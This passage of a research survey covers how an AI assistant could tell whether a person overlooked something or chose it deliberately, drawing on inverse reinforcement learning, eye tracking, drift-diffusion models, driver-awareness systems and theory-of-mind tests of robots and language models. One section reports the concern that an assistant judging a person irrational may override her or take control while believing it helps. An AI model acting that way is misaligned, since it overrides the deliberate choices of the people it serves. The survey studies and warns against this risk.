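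Now the assistant marks the ice on a dashboard display. If Ann has been overlooking ice, suppose she now notices it 95% of the time and still follows her plan 95% of the time. The chance that she drives straight on is then

(0.95 × 0.05) + (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.095.

If she doesn't mind ice, the display makes no difference and the chance is still 0.71.

| What Ann does after the warning | Probability if she overlooks ice | Probability if she doesn't mind it | Updated chance that she overlooks ice |
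|---|---|---|---|
| Drives around the ice | 0.905 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Drives straight on | 0.095 | 0.71 | 12% |

If she drives around the ice on three trips with a warning, the chance that she had been overlooking it rises to 97%. The assistant should choose at random which trips get a warning. If it warned her only in bad weather, when she drives more carefully anyway, it might mistake the weather's effect for the warning's.

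Ann may also miss the display, especially if it lights up often. The assistant would then wrongly take her lack of response as a sign that she doesn't mind ice, so it needs to know how often she notices the warnings.

### When the warning changes what she wants

The test assumes that the warning affects only what Ann notices. But a loud alarm may give her a new reason to drive around the ice, such as wanting the noise to stop or not wanting to look reckless. Suppose the warning persuades a driver who doesn't mind ice to avoid it on 60% of the trips on which she would have driven over it. She now drives around it with a probability of

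1 − (0.71 × 0.4) ≈ 0.72.

This is much closer to the 0.905 for a driver who had been overlooking ice. Three detours now raise the chance that Ann was overlooking ice to only 67%, but an assistant that ignored this effect would still calculate 97%. If the warning persuaded such drivers about 87% of the time, the two kinds of driver would detour equally often and the test could not distinguish them.

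The problem may be worse in Ann's lab. If the lab's AI agent reminds her to read the diversity section, she may conclude that the lab cares about diversity work. She might then rank an applicant higher to please the lab, even if she had already been reading the section on every CV and giving it little weight. The agent would wrongly conclude that she had been skipping the section.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar problem with advertising, which can inform shoppers about a product they already had reason to want or manipulate them into buying it. A system that sees only the purchases may conclude in both cases that the shoppers really like the product. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a machine overrides a person's values when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves those values badly. To apply this definition, the assistant would already need to know Ann's values,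 which the test was meant to reveal.

One partial solution is to give a similar warning about something harmless, such as a damp patch of road. If Ann avoids that too, she is probably just complying with the warnings. The assistant could use her response to estimate how persuasive its warnings are, though too many false alarms would teach her to ignore the assistant.

The assistant could also stop the warnings. If they had only made her notice the ice, she should start driving over it again. If she keeps avoiding it, her values may have changed, or the warnings may have taught her to look for ice. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods for inferring the goals of imperfect people assume that their behaviour follows a fixed rule. The paper drops this assumption so that an observer can study someone who is still learning.

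### Asking about values and attention separately

Ann's answers can help if the assistant asks about her values and her attention separately. Before a trip, it could ask whether she would add ten seconds to her journey to avoid a patch of ice. She can answer that without knowing how observant she is. If she says yes but keeps driving over ice, she is probably overlooking it. If the assistant asked only whether she saw the ice, her answer could mislead it, because she tends to overestimate her own attention.

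Ann's answer about her values isn't conclusive either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed what people said they valued. Ann may also give the responsible answer, that she avoids ice, whether or not it is true. The assistant therefore needs forward models of both how she answers questions and how she drives.

### Inferring beliefs and values together

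Researchers had begun to infer what people value and what they know from the same actions before Armstrong and Mindermann published their argument. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, described each possible person by their values, beliefs, weakness for immediate rewards, and randomness. They then used Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

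In one example, a man passes a closed noodle shop on a long route to a vegetarian café. He may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or he may have wanted the café all along and taken the long way to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. The route suggests that he likes noodles if he thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if he knew it was closed.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either this route or another in which someone ends up at a doughnut shop. For each route, the three most common kinds of explanation, which included false beliefs, were also the three that the model rated highest. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Even so, 54% thought the person preferred the café, and the model gave this a probability of 59%.

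The 54% figure is too close to half to show that most people would agree. Because the person in the story had no real preferences to check, the comparison tests whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether either is correct. The model also doesn't represent attention separately, so it treats someone who walked past a "closed" sign without noticing it the same as someone who never had a chance to see it.

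A known bias can even make values easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so the observer learns nothing about which reward she wants. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, a driver who overlooks ice may reveal which route she would prefer without ice, but only to an observer who knows she overlooks it.

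Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, came closer to the problem of attention. They combined Ho and colleagues' idea of a construal with the inference of values:

P(values, construal | actions) ∝ P(actions | values, construal) × P(values, construal).

The mazes had a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some blocks contained light-blue notches that people could walk through, but a person who didn't pay attention to them would treat each block as solid. In one case, a simulated person preferred the pink goal but overlooked the notches. She could reach pink without them in only one of three mazes, so she went to pink once and yellow twice.

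An observer can still identify her preference, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose people go to the wrong goal 5% of the time, and the observer initially considers all four combinations of preference and attention equally likely.

| Explanation | Expected choices in the three mazes | Probability of one pink and two yellow, in that order |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | Pink, yellow, yellow | 0.857 |
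| Prefers pink, notices notches | Pink, pink, pink | 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.045 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | Yellow, yellow, yellow | 0.045 |

An observer who considers all four explanations is about 90% sure that she prefers pink, while one who assumes that everyone notices the notches is 95% sure that she prefers yellow. The maze with an accessible pink goal is essential because, without it, someone who overlooks the notches would choose yellow every time, whichever color she preferred.

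In the study, the method that inferred values and construals together correctly identified the preference for pink, while the method that inferred only values gave yellow with high confidence. Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% correctly inferred the preference for pink. In the three easier cases, at least 98% were right.

Rane and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between people's judgements and those of the joint method, compared with 0.76 for the method that inferred only values. Both figures rest on four cases, so the difference is weak evidence. The researchers also told participants that some people might not pay attention to notches, and that everyone would go to their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment shows that people can use these assumptions when given them, but not that they would think of them unprompted.

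The researchers also chose the notches in advance as the only thing a person might overlook. They acknowledge that such a simple model would be inadequate in real settings, which have far more features.

### When the model of the person is wrong

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when the observer's model of the person is wrong, and its result for small errors is fairly reassuring. If a person is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, the values that its method infers work about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour does. However, this holds only if a single set of values, close to the true ones, explains what the person does in every setting. An added reward for ice fit poorly in the driving simulations, which suggests that a habit of overlooking ice may not meet this condition.

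A person may also have noticed something the observer missed. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If 25% of patients have low blood pressure but the records omit it, an observer may conclude that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong. An observer who trusts the doctors would suspect that the records are incomplete. The data fit both explanations, so the choice depends on whether the observer trusts the records or the doctors more.

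Benac and colleagues propose a method that assumes the doctors decided well. It first finds the values that best explain the recorded decisions, then finds the smallest adjustment for each patient that would make the remaining decisions look sensible. A large total adjustment suggests that the records may lack something important, though the method can't recover the missing facts.

The assistant in Ann's car should also consider that she may have driven straight on because she had seen a lorry spreading salt on that stretch of road. In that case, the assistant lacks information that Ann had, and she neither overlooked the ice nor has an unusual attitude to it.

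Assuming that people choose almost optimally can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a project that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But if most drivers had overlooked a good shortcut, a method based on this assumption could wrongly infer that they disliked it.

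### Two kinds of mistake

An assistant can mistake an oversight for a preference, or a preference for an oversight. Rane and colleagues give several examples of the first mistake. People may not claim financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and a shopper may buy an expensive product because she missed a cheaper one. If a recommender system infers that she prefers expensive products, it may show her more of them and make the cheaper ones even easier to miss. Similarly, an assistant that inferred Ann likes ice might choose icier routes for her.

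The second mistake can lead a machine to interfere with people's deliberate decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that even a machine that aims only to serve a person's preferences may have reason to take control from her if it considers her irrational. They also note that their mathematics doesn't yet capture ideas like self-determination. An assistant that wrongly diagnosed inattention could therefore override Ann while calculating that it was helping her.

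How sure the assistant should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the loss if it fails to help when Ann has overlooked the ice, and C the cost of intervening when she has made a deliberate choice. If intervening prevents the whole loss, the assistant should do so when the probability that she overlooked the ice is greater than

C / (C + L).

An assistant needs much less evidence to give a quiet warning than to take control. In the earlier driving example, Ann lost three points by driving over the ice. If she loses half a point for an unwanted warning, the assistant should warn her when it is more than about 14% sure that she has overlooked the ice. If she loses 10 points for unwanted braking, the assistant should brake only when it is more than about 77% sure.

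How serious these downsides are depends partly on Ann's values, including how much she minds a machine interfering with her driving. She could tell the assistant in advance which warnings she wants and whether it may ever brake for her. But her preferences shouldn't be the only consideration when the ice also endangers other people. If she might skid into a cyclist, the assistant has a reason to warn her even if it is certain that she has seen the ice and doesn't mind it.

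## What gaze and response times add

An assistant that sees only how Ann drives can't easily tell whether she overlooked a patch of ice or saw it and didn't mind. A timed recording of her eye movements would show whether she looked at the ice and for how long. This data can show that she had no chance to take something in, but it is much weaker evidence that she did.

### What an eye tracker records

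Eyes move in jumps and stay almost still for a fraction of a second between them. Vision scientists call each of these pauses a fixation. People see fine detail only in the area they are fixating, which is about two degrees across, or roughly two centimetres at reading distance. An eye tracker uses a camera to work out where each fixation falls and how long it lasts.

Gaze trackers vary greatly in accuracy. The laboratory tracker used in *MAAD* (Gopinath, Rosman and colleagues, 2021), a study of drivers' awareness, was typically accurate to within half a degree, but people had to keep their chins on a rest. Tracking gaze is harder with a dashboard camera. If the camera is wrong by five degrees when Ann looks 50 metres ahead, it misplaces her gaze by more than four metres, so the agent could conclude that she is looking at a cyclist when she is looking at a car in the next lane.

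An observer can infer more from a short viewing time than from a long one. Suppose the diversity section of a CV has 150 words and Ann reads 240 words a minute, so she needs about 38 seconds to read it. If she looks at it for only two seconds, she can't have read it all, but if she looks at it for 40 seconds, she may have read every word or may have been thinking about something else.

### Looking without noticing

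People can look straight at something and miss it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last case. Twenty of the 24 didn't notice it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

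Three-quarters of the radiologists who looked at the gorilla missed it, even if we count all four who saw it as having looked. An agent that treated a fixation as proof of noticing would have been wrong about most of them. The rate doesn't apply to Ann, though, because nobody expects a gorilla in a lung scan, while reviewers know that a CV may have a diversity section.

Expertise can make such misses more or less likely. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes a simulated traffic stop in which 58% of police trainees, but only a third of experienced officers, failed to notice a gun on the dashboard. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found the opposite with fingerprint analysts, who missed a large gorilla hidden in a print more often than novices did. They attribute this to the analysts' skill at filtering out what doesn't matter for the match. The difference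 may be that the gun mattered to the officers' work, while the gorilla was largely irrelevant to the analysts'. An agent that counted every miss as a fault would mistake the analysts' skill for poor performance.

### Attending without looking

The opposite error is to conclude that Ann ignored something because she never looked at it. In *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much people take in from places they aren't looking at. Each of 31 people saw three patches on a screen. Two held 100 orange and cyan dots, and the person earned more by choosing the one with more dots of a target colour. The third patch had no coloured dots and couldn't be chosen.

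Shortly after the person began looking at one of the dotted patches, a letter flashed on each of the three patches for 150 milliseconds. After choosing, people reported the letters they had seen. They were better at reporting the letter on the dotted patch they weren't looking at than the letter on the irrelevant patch. Their accuracy also rose with the value of the dotted patch they weren't looking at, relative to the one they were. So people attended to both options while looking at one, and attended more to the other when its relative value was higher.

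Ann's assistant can't flash letters onto the road. Measuring the pupil may be less intrusive. In *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm*, Naber, Savva and colleagues (2026) report a way to use the pupil to track attention as it shifts without eye movements. This is also a laboratory method, and pupils respond to changes in light, which are common on a road.

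### A model of gaze and choice

Gaze becomes more useful when an observer has a forward model that links it to behaviour. The most influential one for simple choices is the attentional drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) introduced in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*. It describes a choice between two items as a running tally, x, that starts at zero. The person chooses the left item if the tally reaches +1 and the right item if it reaches −1. Every millisecond the tally changes by an amount that depends on where the person is looking:

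looking left: x_t = x_{t−1} + d(r_left − θ r_right) + ε_t

looking right: x_t = x_{t−1} + d(θ r_left − r_right) + ε_t

Here r_left and r_right are the person's ratings of the two items, d sets the speed, and ε is random noise. The discount parameter θ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of the item the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if θ is 0, the other item's value has no effect until the person looks back at it.

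Suppose Ann is choosing between soup on the left, which she rates 5, and curry on the right, which she rates 6. Krajbich and colleagues' best estimates for their participants as a group were d = 0.0002 and θ = 0.3. While she looks at the soup, the tally moves on average by

0.0002 × (5 − 0.3 × 6) = 0.00064

per millisecond, so a glance of 400 milliseconds takes it from 0 to about 0.26, a quarter of the way to ordering soup. While she looks at the curry, it moves by

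0.0002 × (0.3 × 5 − 6) = −0.0009

per millisecond, and an equally long glance takes it down by 0.36, to about −0.10. With equal looking times she drifts towards the curry, as her ratings suggest she should. But if she spends more than about 58% of the time looking at the soup, she drifts towards the soup. Noise matters as well. With the fitted value, it typically shifts the tally by about 0.4 in 400 milliseconds, which is more than either glance does.

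Ann can therefore order the soup even though she likes the curry better, and a record of her gaze might show that she hardly looked at the curry.

Krajbich and colleagues tested the model on 39 people, who rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs of them. A discount of 0.3 fitted the choices and response times significantly better than either 0 or 1. People tended to choose the item they had looked at last and the one they had looked at for longer. People who looked left first more often also chose the left item more often.

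Response times were also informative, because people decided about 211 milliseconds faster for each extra point of difference between two ratings. A long hesitation therefore suggests that Ann finds two dishes about equally good. A quick order is harder to interpret, because she may like one dish far more than the other or may never have considered the other.

### Does gaze drive the choice or follow it?

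Krajbich and colleagues had some evidence that people don't simply look longer at what they already like. The first glance was no more likely to land on the better-rated snack and, excluding the first and last glances, how long people looked at an item didn't depend on its rating. Experiments that control attention provide more direct evidence. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) found that steering people's attention shifted their judgements about what they saw in the direction the model predicts. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* cites other studies in which fixations appear to cause the bias.

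The strongest challenge comes from a team that includes Krajbich. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two predictions of the model on data from earlier snack experiments. The first follows from the equations. Subtracting the second from the first, without the noise, gives the difference that gaze makes:

d(1 − θ)(r_left + r_right).

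The predicted effect of gaze grows with the sum of the ratings. Soup and curry rated 5 and 6 sum to 11, while two dishes rated 1 and 2 sum to 3, so gaze should matter nearly four times as much for the first pair. The last glance should therefore predict the choice better when people like both options. But in four datasets, the link between the last glance and the choice was either unrelated to the sum of the ratings or weaker when the sum was higher.

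The second prediction is that the gap in looking time between the chosen and the rejected item should be larger when people choose against their own ratings than in ordinary choices. If gaze drives choice, someone who picks the snack she rated lower has probably spent much of the time looking at it. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in any dataset.

They propose that much of the link between gaze and choice arises after the decision. In their alternative model, gaze has no effect on the choice. Once a person has decided, her eyes move to the chosen item about a third of a second later on average, usually arriving before she presses the key. This would explain why people so often choose what they looked at last. It also predicts that they should look at the chosen item even more just after pressing the key, and most participants did. But the unchosen snack usually disappeared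 at that moment, so people may have been looking away from something they expected to vanish.

The alternative model also doesn't fully account for the data. People's looking times predicted their choices more strongly than it allows. In trials with two or three glances, a longer first glance made people more likely to choose the item they had looked at first, and the model doesn't account for this effect when the decision comes later. A hybrid model, in which gaze first shapes the choice and then follows it, still made the wrong prediction about choices that went against people's ratings.

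Gaze therefore seems likely to affect choice, but probably by less than the original estimates imply. Zylberberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which directing people's attention typically shifted their choices by only 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. A model that discounts the unattended item by 70% would predict a much larger shift.

In *Dynamic attribute activation explains gaze biases in choice*, Yang and Bhatia (2026) report three studies that tracked people's eyes while they thought aloud. They conclude that looking at an option brings its attributes to mind, and that those attributes then affect the choice. Looking at the soup might remind Ann that it is warm and filling. The effect weakens when the appeal of the options conflicts with the person's goal. For instance, if Ann had to decide which of two tempting desserts to give up, thinking about how good one would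 taste would be no reason to give it up. An observer who assumed that looking at an item always makes a person more likely to choose it would misjudge such a choice.

Covert attention is a further complication because the attentional drift-diffusion model applies the same discount to an unseen option and to one that the person is following out of the corner of her eye. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to choose the option they weren't looking at, but this bias was smaller when they had correctly reported the letter on that option. A longer account of this research appeared in January 2026 as *Bidirectional links between covert attention and value-guided choice* and had been retitled *Covert attention dynamically shapes decision making* by June. It concludes that value draws covert attention, that covert attention in turn changes value, and that covert attention and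 gaze have competing effects on choice.

An agent that watches Ann's eyes as she chooses should therefore give more weight to her early glances than to her last one, because the last one may only reveal what she is about to order.

### Estimating what a driver is aware of

A driver looking at a car also needs to remember the cyclist she saw two seconds ago. Gopinath and colleagues use the term "attended awareness" for the parts of a scene that a person has recently attended to and is probably still aware of. Their model takes a video of the road and a rough estimate of the driver's gaze, and produces a map that gives each location an awareness value, M, between 0 and 1.

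The model is a neural network, and its designers built their assumptions about people into the penalties it receives during training. One penalty is (M − 1)² wherever the driver is looking, which pushes the network to treat looking as full awareness. Another makes awareness fade, so that from one frame to the next

M_new ≈ (1 − δ) × M_old,

where δ is a small rate of forgetting. At five frames a second and an invented rate of 5% per frame, awareness of a cyclist would fall from 1 to 0.60 after two seconds and to 0.28 after five. A third penalty discourages changes in total awareness over the whole scene, because the designers assume that attention has a limited capacity. The network also shifts its estimates as objects move, so awareness of the cyclist travels with the cyclist.

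To train and test it, Gopinath and colleagues recorded 23 licensed drivers watching road videos as if supervising a self-driving car. In some sessions the drivers had to read on-screen text, or watch the video blurred or upside down. Other people then viewed about 54,000 short clips with the driver's gaze marked on them and rated from 1 to 5 whether the driver was aware of a particular spot.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's mean squared error against these ratings was about 0.14. A simpler method, which blurred past gaze points and moved them along with the scene, had an error between 0.36 and 0.46. This is a weak baseline, because always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. When the model was trained without the raters' judgements, its error rose to 0.26.

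A larger problem is that nobody asked the drivers what they had noticed. The raters judged awareness from the same gaze that the model used, so the test shows how well the model reproduces an onlooker's judgments. The raters and the model would probably both have wrongly concluded that Drew, Võ and Wolfe's 12 radiologists saw the gorilla. Gopinath and colleagues describe the ratings as imperfect and as a first step. They acknowledge that people can be aware of things in peripheral vision, but concentrate on fixations because people tend to fixate on hazards.

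Later work has tried to fill some of these gaps. Zhu, Misu and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Driver Situation Awareness Prediction using Human Visual Sensory and Memory Mechanism*, ran a driving-simulator experiment and predicted awareness better when they included peripheral as well as central vision. Their model also accounted for memory and each object's properties. *Assessing Drivers' Situation Awareness in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) treats perceiving a vehicle, interpreting the situation and anticipating what happens next as separate steps. Gaze is a direct input to the first step, expressed as the probability that the driver has fixated each vehicle. *Quantitative Evaluation of driver's situation awareness in virtual driving* (2024) calculates an overall awareness score from eye movements.

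Several projects from 2026 focus on an earlier step, working out what the driver is looking at. *TransGaze-Object* (2026) takes an image of the driver's face and a set of objects in the traffic, and predicts which object, if any, the driver is looking at. An assistant would most need this information in dense traffic, but according to *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding* (2026), earlier methods often don't fully determine which object the driver is looking at in those conditions.

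### What new European cars must detect

The European Union has required all new cars and vans to have an advanced driver distraction warning system, which watches the driver's eyes, since 7 July 2026 (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). The rule also covers trucks and buses, according to Norman's *EU mandates driver distraction warning tech in cars* (2026). The European Union had applied the same technical requirements to new types of vehicle since July 2024.

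These systems use infrared cameras to follow the driver's eyes and head. According to Internet Info Agency's *EU Mandates Driver Distraction Warning Systems in All New Cars from 2026* (2026), the car gives a visible and audible warning if the driver's eyes stay off the road ahead for more than 3.5 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 97 metres in that time. A United Nations regulation with the same purpose, based on the EU rule, was adopted in March 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) describes it as covering systems that detect when a driver looks away from driving for a prolonged time.

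The rule therefore deals with where a driver's eyes point, but she can look at the road and still miss something on it. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes a study by Pammer and colleagues in which people looked at photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds and judged whether it was safe to drive. Although they were looking for hazards, one in ten didn't report a child running towards the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing close to it. A distraction warning would not have gone off, because they were looking in the right place.

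The warnings are still useful. A driver who has been reading her phone for four seconds has certainly missed something, and the system can warn her without identifying what it was. *Cross-Paradigm Evaluation of Gaze-Based Semantic Object Identification for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) similarly rates current monitors as effective at catching obvious inattention, such as phone use or closed eyes, and calls a deeper understanding of the driver's awareness the next frontier.

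### Response times and the individual

Psychologists have also tried to measure attentional biases with a stopwatch. In the dot-probe task, two pictures or words appear side by side, one threatening and one neutral. They vanish, a dot appears where one of them was, and the person presses a key as soon as she sees it. If her attention was already on the threatening picture, she should respond faster when the dot appears there. Her bias score is

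average time when the dot replaces the neutral picture − average time when it replaces the threatening one.

A score above zero suggests that threats attract her attention. The trouble is that the score for any one person is mostly noise.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose people's true biases average 6 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 8. Each person's response times vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, and she completes 80 trials of each kind. The random error in her score then has a standard deviation of

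100 × √(2/80) ≈ 16 milliseconds.

With 100 participants, a researcher can measure the group average to within about 3.5 milliseconds either way, so an average of 6 is clear evidence of a bias. But a single person with a score of 6 could have a true bias anywhere between about −25 and 37. Psychologists summarise this with a figure called reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

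8² / (8² + 16²) = 0.2.

A common target for judging individuals is 0.8 or higher. Reaching 0.8 in this example would take about 1,250 trials of each kind per person, or nearly an hour and a half at two seconds a trial.

In *Unreliability of the dot probe task*, Schmukle (2005) tested word and picture versions of the task and concluded that it was completely unreliable in people without a clinical condition. Xu, Passell and colleagues (2024) tested 36 variations on 9,600 people and found no evidence that any variation was reliable.

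Other response-time tasks vary widely in reliability. In *The reliability paradox*, Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018) gave people seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart, and found reliabilities from 0 to 0.82. They point out that researchers favour tasks in which nearly everyone shows the effect. If everyone shows it to a similar degree, the task is good for demonstrating the effect but poor for telling people apart.

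Individual estimates from gaze data need the same caution. When Krajbich and colleagues fitted their model to each person separately, the discount parameter averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Some of that spread must be estimation error, since each person made only 100 choices, but a single session isn't enough to tell how much.

The agent in Ann's lab can at least check its own measurements by recording how long each reviewer spends on the diversity section and comparing the times for odd-numbered and even-numbered CVs. If the reviewers who skim the section in one half also skim it in the other, reading time reflects a stable habit. If reviewers' times in the two halves are unrelated, the agent has no grounds for singling out Ann, even if the lab as a whole clearly reads that section too fast.

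## Machines that track what people have noticed

Several research groups have built machines that track what someone else has seen or is attending to. In the main tests, a robot followed real people but recorded only who was in the room, learning agents inferred the attention of simulated players, and language models answered questions about characters in stories. These tests covered single events or a player's attention at one moment, not habits. Banerjee and colleagues estimated habits, but only in simulated drivers. The AI agent that Belardinelli and colleagues describe in Ann's lab exists only as a worked example.

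### A robot that follows who saw what

Psychologists use false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves it to a box. A child passes by saying that Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) gave a version of this task to Pepper, a humanoid robot.

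Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids. One camera filmed the table and another the people. Whenever the software detected that someone had moved a cube, or had entered or left the room, the robot updated its model of what each person believed. As in the example of the cancelled train, the model treated people who saw the action as knowing about it and left everyone else's beliefs unchanged.

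Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot took part in 25 runs, and the robot correctly identified their false beliefs every time. In most runs, though, it missed at least one action, most often because someone moved a cube too fast for the camera. The experimenters then asked the person to repeat the action. The perfect score therefore shows that the reasoning works when the robot has seen everything. In an office, nobody would repeat a missed action, and the robot would misjudge what people believed.

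The robot also tracked beliefs about beliefs. In a harder task, a cube starts in box 1 and person A leaves the room. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves, and C moves it back. A then returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again. Both A and B now correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each wrongly thinks the other believes it is in box 1. Dissing and Bolander invented this task on paper, and the robot passed it without any new programming.

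However, being in the room is a poor guide to paying attention. The robot's logic has a separate statement for whether one person is watching another, but the software sets it to true whenever both are present. Under this rule, someone who was reading a message while Anne moved the cube would count as having seen her do it, and everyone who watched the gorilla video would count as having seen the gorilla.

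Later work has made such robots more capable without changing this. The robot in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* also plans its own actions, so that it and a person can work towards a goal without first agreeing who will do what. Belardinelli and Bolander think their logic of attention could be used directly in such systems, because both describe events in the same way. The robot would need evidence of what each person was attending to, such as their gaze, and that evidence is much less certain than evidence of who is in the room.

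### Learning agents that infer attention

An agent can also learn to infer attention from behaviour without using formal logic. Long, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained neural networks to do this in simple computer games. In one game, Spread, three players move around a flat space and earn points for occupying landmarks, so they do best if each goes to a different one. Every player has attention weights, numbers that determine how strongly each landmark, each other player and the boundary affects its next move.

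The training has three stages:

1. A player learns the game while the researchers record its attention weights, what it observed and what it did.
2. A second network learns from this record to work back from observations and actions to the weights.
3. The player applies the second network to its teammates and learns to adjust its own weights in response.

For example, if a teammate seems to be concentrating on the nearest landmark, the player can turn to another one.

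Long and colleagues tested the second network on simulated players whose true weights they could look up. It almost always identified what a player gave most weight to. Nobody can test it this directly on people, because there is no record of a person's true attention to check its answers against.

The network was trained on one player's own history and models other players as if they distributed their attention in the same way. Long and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only for players of the same type. This would be a serious limitation in Ann's lab, because a network trained on reviewers who read everything would model Ann as another such reviewer and could miss the difference the lab wants to find.

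Five people also played alongside the agents. In Spread, agents that inferred their teammates' attention scored an average of 332 points, compared with 272 for agents that had attention weights but made no such inferences, and 17 for agents trained by a standard method. The agents that inferred attention did best in four of the five roles that people played.

These scores measure teamwork and don't show whether the inferred weights matched what the human players were attending to, because the accuracy test covered only simulated players. Unlike the other agents, those that inferred attention also received a record of what their teammates had just observed and done, and that record alone may explain part of their advantage.

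### From what someone perceived to what they believe

Researchers usually test language models on written stories like the one about Sally and Anne. In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) split the problem into two steps. A model first has to work out who perceived each event, and then what each person believes as a result. The researchers took 600 short stories, each with a question, and a set of conversations that people join and leave, and labelled who perceived each sentence or remark. In one conversation, Gianna goes off to change her clothes, Sara and Javier discuss training a pet called Bruno, and Gianna comes back.

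The eight models were fairly good at the first step, naming the right perceivers, on average, for 78% of the sentences in the stories and 93% of the remarks in the conversations. They had more trouble with the second step. Even with a correct list of who had perceived what, GPT-4 Turbo answered only 72% of the false-belief questions about the stories correctly, and Llama-3 70B only 32%. When a simple program deleted everything the character hadn't perceived, both models scored at least 98%.

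So the models struggled to set aside facts that the character didn't have. Deleting those facts only partly solved the problem, because four of the five models Jung and colleagues tested this way then did worse on stories where the character's belief was true.

In *DEL-ToM*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used dynamic epistemic logic to check a language model's reasoning. They generated 20,000 stories and used a program to calculate the correct beliefs after each sentence with the product update. GPT-4o-mini reasoned through the same stories one sentence at a time, and the researchers marked each step right or wrong by comparing it with the program's answer. They then trained another model to give such marks on its own. A small language model could make up to 1,024 attempts at a new question, and the answer whose attempts earned the highest total marks was chosen.

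This raised Qwen3-4B's average score from 75.1% to 84.5%, and Llama 3.2-3B's from 47.4% to 81%. Choosing the most common answer without using the marks brought no improvement. The results may be slightly inflated, because Wu and colleagues used the best-performing of four ways to combine the marks for each step. On a separate set of handwritten stories, Qwen3-4B improved by 5 percentage points.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, tested larger and more recent models. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4 answered 89% of questions about one character's belief correctly, but only 60% of questions about what one character believes that another believes. Lei and colleagues improved on this by having the model build each character's version of events in turn. Suppose Alice puts a key in a box and leaves, and Bob then moves it to a drawer. To find out where Alice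 thinks Bob believes the key is, the method does the following:

1. It turns the story into a running list of facts, including where the key and each person are after every event.
2. It makes Alice's version of the list by keeping the periods when she was in the room and otherwise carrying forward what she last believed.
3. It makes Bob's version in the same way, but starts from Alice's version instead of the true one.
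4. It takes the answer from the end of Bob's version.

In Alice's version the key never leaves the box, so the answer is the box, even though Bob knows the key is in the drawer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers under each method, for 400 questions about stories and 324 about conversations.

| Model | Stories, step by step | Stories, with versions | Conversations, step by step | Conversations, with versions |
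|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% | 100% | 88.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 98.5% | 83.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5% | 100% | 81.5% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 | 76.0% | 99.5% | 68.8% | 86.1% |

With this method, GPT-5.4 processed about 6,600 tokens (the small units into which a language model divides text) for each question about a story, compared with 600 for ordinary prompting.

The method carries beliefs forward much as the Inertia rule does in the logic of attention. Unlike that logic, it also lets people correct mistaken beliefs. If Alice comes back and sees the key in the drawer, her version changes. But each version is a single definite list of facts, and anything missing from the list counts as false. The method therefore seems unable to distinguish a reviewer who has no view about an applicant's diversity work from one who believes there wasn't any.

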